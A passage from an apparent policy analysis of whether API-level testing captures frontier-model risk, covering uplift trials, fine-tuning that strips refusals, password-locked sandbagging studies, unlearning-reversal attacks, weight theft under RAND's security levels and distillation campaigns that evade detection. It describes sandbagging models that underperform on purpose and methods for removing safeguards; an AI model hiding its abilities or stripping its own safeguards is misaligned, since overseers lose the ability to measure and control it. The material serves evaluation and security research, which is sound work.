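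Some trials test only written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Amazon used before releasing a model. People with limited scientific training planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks using either the model or ordinary internet search. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model received expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material benefit over internet search only for radiological attacks. Carrying out an attack also takes practical work, at which novices often failed in the laboratory trial.

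### What the 2025 trial says about current models

The models in the Hong trial are now well over a year old, and they failed partly because of mistakes that newer models no longer make. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks in November 2026. They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them by hand.

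Of the 56 people in the AI group who had asked for the right materials, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Many had also asked for wrong pieces and then used those. Twelve people produced the correct result, which is 41 per cent of the 29 but only 21 per cent of the 56. The original analysis counted all 56, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. Bad advice from the models explains at least some of the difference between the two rates. Models from 2026 avoid several of these errors and cope better with poor prompts, so a new trial could find a larger benefit.

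A smaller experiment suggests how quickly such results can become outdated. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The figure doesn't measure the effect on laboratory work, because the task was programming. But it shows that changing the model can change what people achieve on the same task in the same time.

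The result for people without AI should remain useful for longer. A co-author of the Hong trial, writing for METR (2026), argues that it helped settle a disagreement among experts about how well novices do on their own. Researchers can use that baseline to interpret a later trial. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

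Repeating the trial for every new model would be difficult. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author instead proposes about two such trials a year, with quicker tests for each release in between. The developer of a closed model could still tighten its safeguards if a late result was alarming, but people could misuse the model in the meantime.

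## Fine-tuning: what it adds and who can do it

The people in these trials used models as the developers had trained them. Fine-tuning lets someone change a model before asking it for help, but most outside testers of closed models can't fine-tune them. That limits an API-level test only if fine-tuning gets much more out of a model than good prompting does. Even then, the limit affects the estimate of public misuse only if ordinary customers can fine-tune the model too.

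### Removing refusals and adding skill

Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing or make it better at a dangerous task. The previous section put a tester's success rate at about c × s, where c is the share of tasks the model could complete without safeguards and s is the share of requests that get past them. Removing refusals raises s, and training in a skill raises c. A helpful-only version with the filters off already has an s close to 100 per cent, so a tester who has one gains little from removing refusals, but still can't tell how far c would rise with more training.

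A model can also fail to show an ability it has, without refusing, because nobody has found the prompt that brings it out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting in a French dictionary is not. Any customer who finds the right prompt can use an ability that a model has in this sense. If an ability appears only after fine-tuning, a customer also needs a way to fine-tune the model.

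### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to measure the effects of both kinds of training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made the larger gpt-oss model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, a computing budget in the millions of dollars and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers), but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

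To remove refusals, researchers rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it on specialist data and gave it practice with a web browser. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

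The model's scores rose substantially on many biology tests, but most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

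The cybersecurity results show added skill more clearly, because the original model never refused those tasks. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 hacking challenges from security competitions. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools and giving up too soon, and hacking practice did little to correct them. The researchers also tried training on a stronger model's successful attempts and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

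In the cybersecurity tests, s was already about 100 per cent and c hardly moved. A tester with a helpful-only version of gpt-oss and a good browser would probably have found most of what this well-funded attacker could get. That supports API-level testing, as long as testers receive a helpful-only version. In biology, a tester who had only the released model would have badly underestimated what the attacker could get.

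The same may not be true of other models. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, which may have left little for further training to add. The extra training dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it first trained the model. A comparison with o4-mini, which had no such cut, suggested that restoring the missing texts would bring no quick gains, but Wallace and colleagues did not try restoring them.

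They also did not fine-tune o3, a closed model, to be more dangerous. In biology, they used a helpful-only version of it as a stand-in for the most an attacker could get by bypassing its safeguards. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal biology test and scored lower on the others. This comparison does not estimate how dangerous o3 could become if someone stole its weights and fine-tuned it.

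According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" threshold in either area. METR reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and published its account in October 2025. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that its staff could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, called six urgent, and reported that OpenAI had adopted nine of the 17.

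One urgent recommendation was to report refusals before and after fine-tuning, so that readers could tell when the model refused to answer and when it was unable to. Another was to train on material closer to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in protocols. METR considered this test especially important because o3, which was close to the "High" threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations. OpenAI acted on both recommendations.

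METR had asked OpenAI for clear threshold criteria and judged that OpenAI had only partly met the request. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so readers can see how much fine-tuning raised the scores, but not how close those scores came to the level OpenAI would have treated as dangerous. METR reviewed the method but did not repeat the training, so its review is weaker support than an independent result. It also noted one case outside OpenAI's threat model, in which a biology company heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

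### Abilities that prompts fail to reveal

Wallace and colleagues could not know whether gpt-oss had abilities that none of their methods brought out. Other researchers avoid this problem by hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one hidden subject usually restored others too, even when each had its own password.

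Recovery was less reliable without good examples. When the researchers trained on answers from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the hidden level. They pointed out that this weakened the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used examples written by an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers, often worked. It did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

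*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test with a model ten times as large. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (performed below their real ability in tests) unless given a password. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify those two from transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal signals. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. Given another 80 person-hours and the ability to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

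Fine-tuning was much better at restoring performance than at identifying sandbagging models. Training on one correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious problem for detecting deceptive models. It matters less for estimating the worst case, because that estimate depends on how high the score can go, not on why it was low before.

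Taylor and colleagues also found that training a model not to refuse did not restore its hidden performance, so a helpful-only version may still underperform without visibly refusing. Training on tasks where the models were performing honestly did not help either. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found little benefit from training on subjects they had never locked. A tester would therefore need permission to fine-tune and at least one correct answer to the kind of task being tested. Some dangerous tasks may be too hard for the people who would have to write that answer.

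These experiments don't show that any commercial model hides abilities this way. Both teams trained their models to underperform, and abilities hidden like this may be unusually easy to recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock into very small models from the start of training, unlocking them took two to four times as much data.

Researchers are also looking for methods that need neither a correct example nor further training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) compares a locked model's internal activity with its activity when it shows part of the hidden ability, in order to find the components responsible and intervene on them directly. The training of one test model changes its internal signals as well as its answers, which should make it harder to unlock. These methods require white-box access.

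### Whether altering a model predicts attacks by prompt

A tester might want to fine-tune a closed model even if no customer could, because people keep inventing new prompts and a tester can't try the ones that don't exist yet. If fine-tuning usually draws out at least as much capability as the best prompts, it can give an estimate that later prompts are unlikely to exceed.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, comparing it to designing a building for several times its expected load. They used eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a model, to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. This gave them 65 models, counting versions from different stages of training. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks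 through prompts and six that altered the model's weights or internal signals.

The table gives the share of multiple-choice biology questions that some of the models answered correctly. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
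| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

With representation rerouting, a tester who could only write prompts would have seen a score close to guessing and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning on no more than 128 examples brought back most of that knowledge. Tamper attack resistance held up best, but it made the model's writing much less fluent.

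The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack whose details most of the researchers did not know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The fine-tuning results therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what a new prompt could achieve, but the estimate was too low for the other five models.

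Many of the estimates were also far too high for someone limited to prompts. For representation rerouting, the fine-tuned score was 38 percentage points above the score for the best prompt. A developer that used the fine-tuned score to forecast public misuse would have greatly overestimated the danger from the prompts then available. Knowing how models respond to alteration improved predictions of the worst prompt attack only modestly. In one comparison, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83. All 65 models were derived from the same small model, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

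### The case for deeper access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and twenty co-authors, some from Apollo Research, had argued that deeper access lets evaluators try more kinds of attack. They also argued that fine-tuning toward a chosen objective can expose latent abilities and hidden behaviour. The later experiments support the claim about fine-tuning, at least for models in which researchers had planted hidden abilities.

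Security is the main objection. Charnock and colleagues consider white-box evaluations the most accurate, but warn that activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, possibly including its weights. Testing through an API or at the developer's offices reduces that risk.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues mainly that answers to repeated queries show faithfully how the system would behave in practice, whatever is going on inside it. This helps auditors assess what the product does now, but it does not help much with abilities that nobody has yet found the right prompt for. The article leaves open when auditors need more access.

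In January 2026, testers still rarely had the access these experiments require. Brundage and colleagues named helpful-only versions and custom fine-tuning as forms of access beyond ordinary queries. Their list of what developers had shared so far included helpful-only versions but not fine-tuning.

### How customers fine-tune a closed model

Some developers sell fine-tuning to customers while keeping the weights on their own servers or those of a cloud company. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads example requests with the answers the model should give. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples for the company's Foundry service and recommends hundreds or thousands. Foundry then trains the model to answer more like the examples.

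Reinforcement fine-tuning uses prompts and a scoring rule instead of example answers. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a service in which the model generates several responses to each prompt and the customer's rule scores them. The service then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Both services usually train only a small set of numbers. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which keeps a large matrix of weights fixed and learns a correction to it that is the product of two much thinner matrices. If the large matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin ones are 16 numbers wide, the service trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Microsoft reports that this does not significantly affect performance, so training fewer numbers mainly reduces cost and is not much of a safeguard.

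The provider continues to run the tuned model, and the customer gets an address for sending it queries. The provider can therefore screen the training data, test the tuned model before anyone uses it, and monitor the queries afterwards. For example, Microsoft lets a customer use a version from a paused training job only after safety evaluations are complete. Research has found such screening imperfect. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several studies showed models to be vulnerable through fine-tuning endpoints.

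### Which models customers can fine-tune

OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out the timetable for winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026, the company stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there. In July, it limited new jobs to organisations that had used a tuned model within the previous 60 days, and it plans to accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

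The choice of models on OpenAI's fine-tuning platform was already narrow. In May, a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* listed only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model for retirement on 23 October, which would leave existing customers with two GPT-4.1 models released in April 2025.

Microsoft also lets customers fine-tune some OpenAI models. In spring 2026, Foundry's list included GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in a private preview. In May, Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to "gated" general availability, which suggests that customers need approval. GPT-5 was the most capable OpenAI model on the list, but it dates from August 2025, and OpenAI plans to remove that version from its own API on 11 December 2026.

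Google offers fine-tuning for newer models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November. Reinforcement fine-tuning covered Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in August. Google also released several Gemini 4 models in November, but did not mention fine-tuning when it announced their features. Gemini 3.8 Flash is still a capable model, and Google uses it by default in CodeMender, its tool for finding and fixing software security flaws.

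Anthropic's models are almost entirely closed to fine-tuning. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock, Amazon's cloud platform for AI models, as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed several of Amazon's own Nova models but still only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. In August, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed no Claude model, only Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models.

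Ordinary customers therefore apparently can't fine-tune the newest flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This objection doesn't undermine the interface premise for those models, because a public attacker, like most testers, is limited to prompts. The premise is weaker for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5 on Foundry. The public lists also omit any private arrangements developers have made with large customers.

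### Giving testers the same endpoint

Where customers can fine-tune a model, the developer can give testers equal access by letting them use the same service, with the same screening. This adds little security risk, because the developer already offers the service to strangers. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for models that customers can modify, and give GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud as an example.

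However, testers with the same endpoint access as customers may still have less time to use it. Microsoft says a training job can take from minutes to hours. If each job takes six hours and a team runs one at a time, it can complete at most 20 in five days, while a customer who continues for six months could complete about 720. The team must also choose training data for each job, and testing a few datasets teaches it little about the others. The developer could speed up the work by exempting testers from the screening, but they would then no longer be working under the same conditions as customers.

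Testing a helpful-only version covers part of this gap, because that version already has its refusals removed, and in the gpt-oss study removing refusals mattered more than adding skill. Wallace and colleagues also point out that some of their datasets took more expertise to build than a novice is likely to have. A helpful-only test may therefore be a fair guide to what an unskilled customer could get from a fine-tuning endpoint. It is less reliable for a trained biologist with good data, or for a model that has had less training than gpt-oss.

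A developer may also open the fine-tuning endpoint after the test. Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available when the model was already on general sale. Testers who had examined the model without fine-tuning would have had less access than its customers later had. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats a decision to enable fine-tuning as a change that can require new tests.

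Even with the same endpoint and enough time to use it, testers could do only what people who go through the provider can do. Someone who stole the weights, or downloaded them after a later release, could fine-tune the model without any screening for as long as they could pay for the computing power.

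## Stolen weights and copied capabilities

The developer runs filters, monitoring and account bans as part of its service, so a thief who copies a model's weights to another machine avoids all of them. Only the trained refusals are stored in the weights, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of those from gpt-oss. The equal-access argument doesn't cover thieves, because its routes premise is that people who reach the model by other means add little risk.

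### What a thief gains

RAND (2024), a nonprofit US research organisation, studied how developers could protect their models' weights and identified only two other things a thief would need to use them. One is the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, which the thief might infer from the weights. The other is computing power to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens by one estimate at the time. The thief would avoid the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

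At half a cent per thousand tokens, a million attempts of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $10,000. If the model gave a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, the thief would get about 100 of them, and no provider could monitor the attempts or close the thief's account. The thief would still have to recognise which answers work. That is fairly easy with attack code, which the thief can run against a copy of the target software, and much harder with a laboratory protocol. Unlimited attempts therefore probably increase the risk of cyberattacks more than the risk of biological weapons.

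A developer that discovers a jailbreak can retrain its filters, close accounts or withdraw the model, but none of these measures affects a stolen copy. The thief can keep that copy for years, fine-tune it as often as money allows and try each new technique on it.

### RAND's five security levels

To find out how weights might be stolen, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. They listed 38 attack methods in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing employees, placing a spy among job applicants, and staging an armed break-in. One requires only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Most of the 38 have precedents outside AI.

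The researchers then sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill. For each method, they combined the experts' opinions into a rough score for how likely each group would be to succeed in one operation. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the protection a developer needs against each group in turn.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
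| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
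| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

A limit on outgoing data works because the weights are so large. With a cap of one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to transfer, which gives the developer time to notice the theft. But some of RAND's experts considered this measure very useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

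The experts disagreed even more about the highest levels. Their views ranged from thinking SL3 would be enough against every attacker to doubting that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The levels are a useful common scale, but the upper ones rest on contested judgement, and nobody has measured how often attacks on an SL4 system succeed.

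### What developers say they can withstand

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard (AI Safety Level 3) sets protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic changed the standard's security requirements to exclude attacks by both sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state, according to the public change log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

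The ASL-3 plans Anthropic published in 2024 included temporary rather than permanent access to weights, approval by a second employee, and fake weights as bait for intruders. These measures resemble RAND's SL3, but the two standards are not equivalent because SL3 is meant to stop insiders in general.

For other developers, the public evidence is thinner. OpenAI requires stronger security controls at its "High" capability threshold, but that requirement alone doesn't show which attackers the controls would stop. In a later study of how to protect the know-how behind AI training, RAND wrote that the measures at its lower levels are close to practices most leading developers "might already be implementing", but this was a guess about the industry and wasn't based on an inspection.

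In version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic recommends that, for models that reach the first weapons threshold, developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". API-level tests mainly provide evidence about product use.

The policy calls for security roughly in line with SL4 at two higher thresholds: when models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and when they could automate the work of top research teams. For the second, developers should argue that even teams backed by top-tier states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This standard doesn't quite fit RAND's scale, on which SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading states but not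 the few they care about most. Stealing weights that could automate AI research might well be one of those few.

These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It promises to follow them in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model. On its own, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use at the threshold for new weapons, which is a weaker promise than SL4. For automated research, it planned "moonshot" projects to reach unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers, and had launched them by April 2026. The need for these projects suggests that it can't yet keep such attackers out.

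### The record so far

By early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. However, a Meta language model leaked online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4's performance. RAND counts one of these cases, and arguably both, as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. These cases show that copies get out, but not that anyone has broken into a leading closed-model developer's servers and taken the weights.

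The lack of a confirmed theft is weaker evidence against theft by an intelligence service than against theft by criminals, because an intelligence service's thefts are less likely to become public. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that criminals have stolen a leading model, and an 80 per cent chance that such a theft would have become public. Hearing of no theft should lower the estimate to about 5 per cent. If the suspect is instead an intelligence service whose thefts become public only 10 per cent of the time, the same 20 per cent estimate falls only to about 18 per cent. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

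### Leaving theft to the security team

Defenders of API-level testing can accept all of this and still deny that it is the evaluators' problem. Prompting a model can't show how well its developer protects the weights. On this view, evaluators should find out what users can get from the product, and security engineers should keep everyone else away from the weights. If the engineers succeed, it doesn't matter what a thief could have done with the weights.

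This is a sensible way to divide the work, and it would be enough if every developer protected every model as well as possible. But strong security is expensive and slows research. RAND expected developers to choose security measures according to each model's assessed risk, and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI do this through capability thresholds. Any developer can then face the circularity already noted in OpenAI's rule, where a test that assumes the model won't be stolen may lead to security too weak to prevent theft.

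An example shows when this circle does harm. Suppose a developer gives SL2 security to models that score below 50 on a dangerous task, and SL4 to all others. The developer's testers have a helpful-only version of the model but can't fine-tune it.

| Model | Testers' score | Score after a thief's fine-tuning | Security the developer chooses | Security the thief's score calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
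| A | 30 | 40 | SL2 | SL2 |
| B | 40 | 65 | SL2 | SL4 |
| C | 55 | 80 | SL4 | SL4 |

Only model B gets too little protection. A cybercrime syndicate that SL4 would probably have stopped may get past SL2, copy the weights and fine-tune the model until it scores 65. The testers also underestimated the thief for models A and C, but the developer still chose the right security. The circle does harm only when the threshold lies between the two scores.

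A developer can avoid this circularity in several ways. It can fine-tune the model in its own tests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can also leave a margin. If it had good reason to think fine-tuning adds no more than 25 points, it could require SL4 for any model that scores 25 or higher. That would protect model B, but the developer would also have to pay for SL4 for model A, which doesn't need it. A third option, which RAND mentions, is to apply strong security by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed.

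Timing makes the default more attractive. A thief can take the weights before outside testers get their week of access to a nearly finished model, and some of the strongest protections may take years to build, according to RAND. Even a well-run test that reveals a dangerous capability shortly before release may therefore come too late to prevent a theft.

The objection is weaker against outside testers than against developers. A developer usually sets its security by its own tests, often on a helpful-only version of the model, and may pay little attention to an outside team's score. Outside API-level results become part of the circular reasoning when a developer cites them to support a decision that a model is below a threshold. Someone should then ask whether the threshold was about public use or theft.

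### Whether only states could steal the weights

A second defence is that only a few states could steal a well-protected model, and those states already have strong models. If the theft gains them only a few months' progress, it adds little danger.

Some evidence supports this. RAND considered eight of its 38 attack methods likely to be feasible only for the two strongest groups of attackers, which are mainly states and groups they sponsor. The usual commercial motive for theft also looks weak. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that attackers would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model, since a state such as Russia lacks the computing infrastructure to compete with OpenAI on price. Without that profit, a thief has less reason to spread the model.

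But the same example counts against the defence. A state with skilled hackers and too few chips to train a leading model has the most to gain from stealing one. RAND's fourth group includes many of the world's intelligence agencies, not just those of the United States and China. RAND cites estimates that North Korea alone may spend $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. The defence also depends on the developer having security good enough to stop criminals. If the developer chose SL2 because of a low test score, as with model B, criminals might be able to steal the model too.

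Even a state that gains little from stolen weights may fail to keep them secret. RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, and cites a press report that WikiLeaks had obtained a collection of the CIA's hacking tools. If a state had a 5 per cent chance each year of losing control of a stolen model, the chance of a leak within five years would be about 23 per cent. If three states held copies independently, the chance of at least one leak would be about 54 per cent. A late leak may do much less harm than an early one, because better models may be publicly available by then.

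A government laboratory could also combine a stolen model with trained scientists, secret data and specialised equipment, which trials with novices don't measure.

### Copying through the API

Someone who can't steal a model's weights can still copy some of what it does. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model, often called the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar answers. Researchers and companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model against the terms of service.

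Distillation complicates the equal-access argument because the copier uses the same interface as the testers but ends up with a model that the original developer doesn't control. Testers who look for dangerous answers would probably miss it. Each request to fix a program or draft a contract is harmless, but the answers to a million such requests can teach another model to do the same tasks.

Some campaigns are far larger than anything a testing team could attempt. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini.

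In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

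According to the agencies, the companies avoided detection by spreading their requests over the developers' own APIs, cloud providers and resellers, and switching automatically to another route when one was blocked. They got around geographic restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. Besides final answers, they tried to collect the models' chains of thought, which give a student model more to learn from. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move such reasoning between models and could have made distillation cheaper.

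China's Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to Chan (2026) in the Associated Press report *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the AP's questions. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that US companies use too, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* noted that American AI companies also face lawsuits over the copyrighted work they trained on.

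The most disputed claim is about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence. Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a leading model in 15 days would be a world record. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried his reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

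Xia's dates give good reason to doubt that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. Those answers could still have played a smaller role, since a company can add new examples in the last stage of training, and Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 in June. The September advisory repeats the accusation and says that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

Some of the advisory's other details are puzzling. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. Updates to the two DeepSeek models might explain this. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes a version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI lets anyone download. None of this disproves the main accusation, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all reported distillation attacks earlier in the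 year. But the figures come from the accusers, and outsiders can't easily check how much of any Chinese model's capability came from an American one.

### Why a copy is not the same as the weights

A distilled copy is usually weaker than its teacher. The student learns only from the answers the copier collected, so it may do well on common programming tasks and badly on rare problems the copier never asked about. The copier gets only the teacher's text, whereas a thief gets its weights. The student may also be a smaller model with less background knowledge. And if the teacher's safeguards blocked questions about dangerous biology, the collected answers will contain little about it.

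Benchmark scores can make the copy look closer to the original than it is. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. A student model trained on benchmark-style questions may match its teacher on benchmarks but do worse on other tasks. However, a company can train the student further with its own reinforcement learning, and the student might eventually overtake its teacher in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

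A copied model does not come with the original service's filters, monitoring or bans, and it learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals. Whoever makes the copy has no reason to include them, since they don't help the model learn the task. The Frontier Model Forum warned in February that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while learning little of the original model's safety training. The copy's safety then depends on the company that makes it, which can add its own safeguards.

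Defences against distillation can also interfere with safety testing. The US agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. An outside team that runs thousands of automated queries from a new account could easily look like it was distilling the model. If the developer's system then made the answers slightly worse, the team would underestimate the model without seeing any refusals. Testers should ask the developer to exempt their accounts, and confirm in their report that it did.

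Outside testers could measure some of the risk from distillation without access to the weights. With the developer's permission, they could collect answers through the API, train an open-weight model on them, and compare that model's dangerous capabilities before and after training. They could afford far fewer than 16 million exchanges, so the result would be a lower bound on what a large company could copy.

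## Insiders, approved partners and harm done by the model itself

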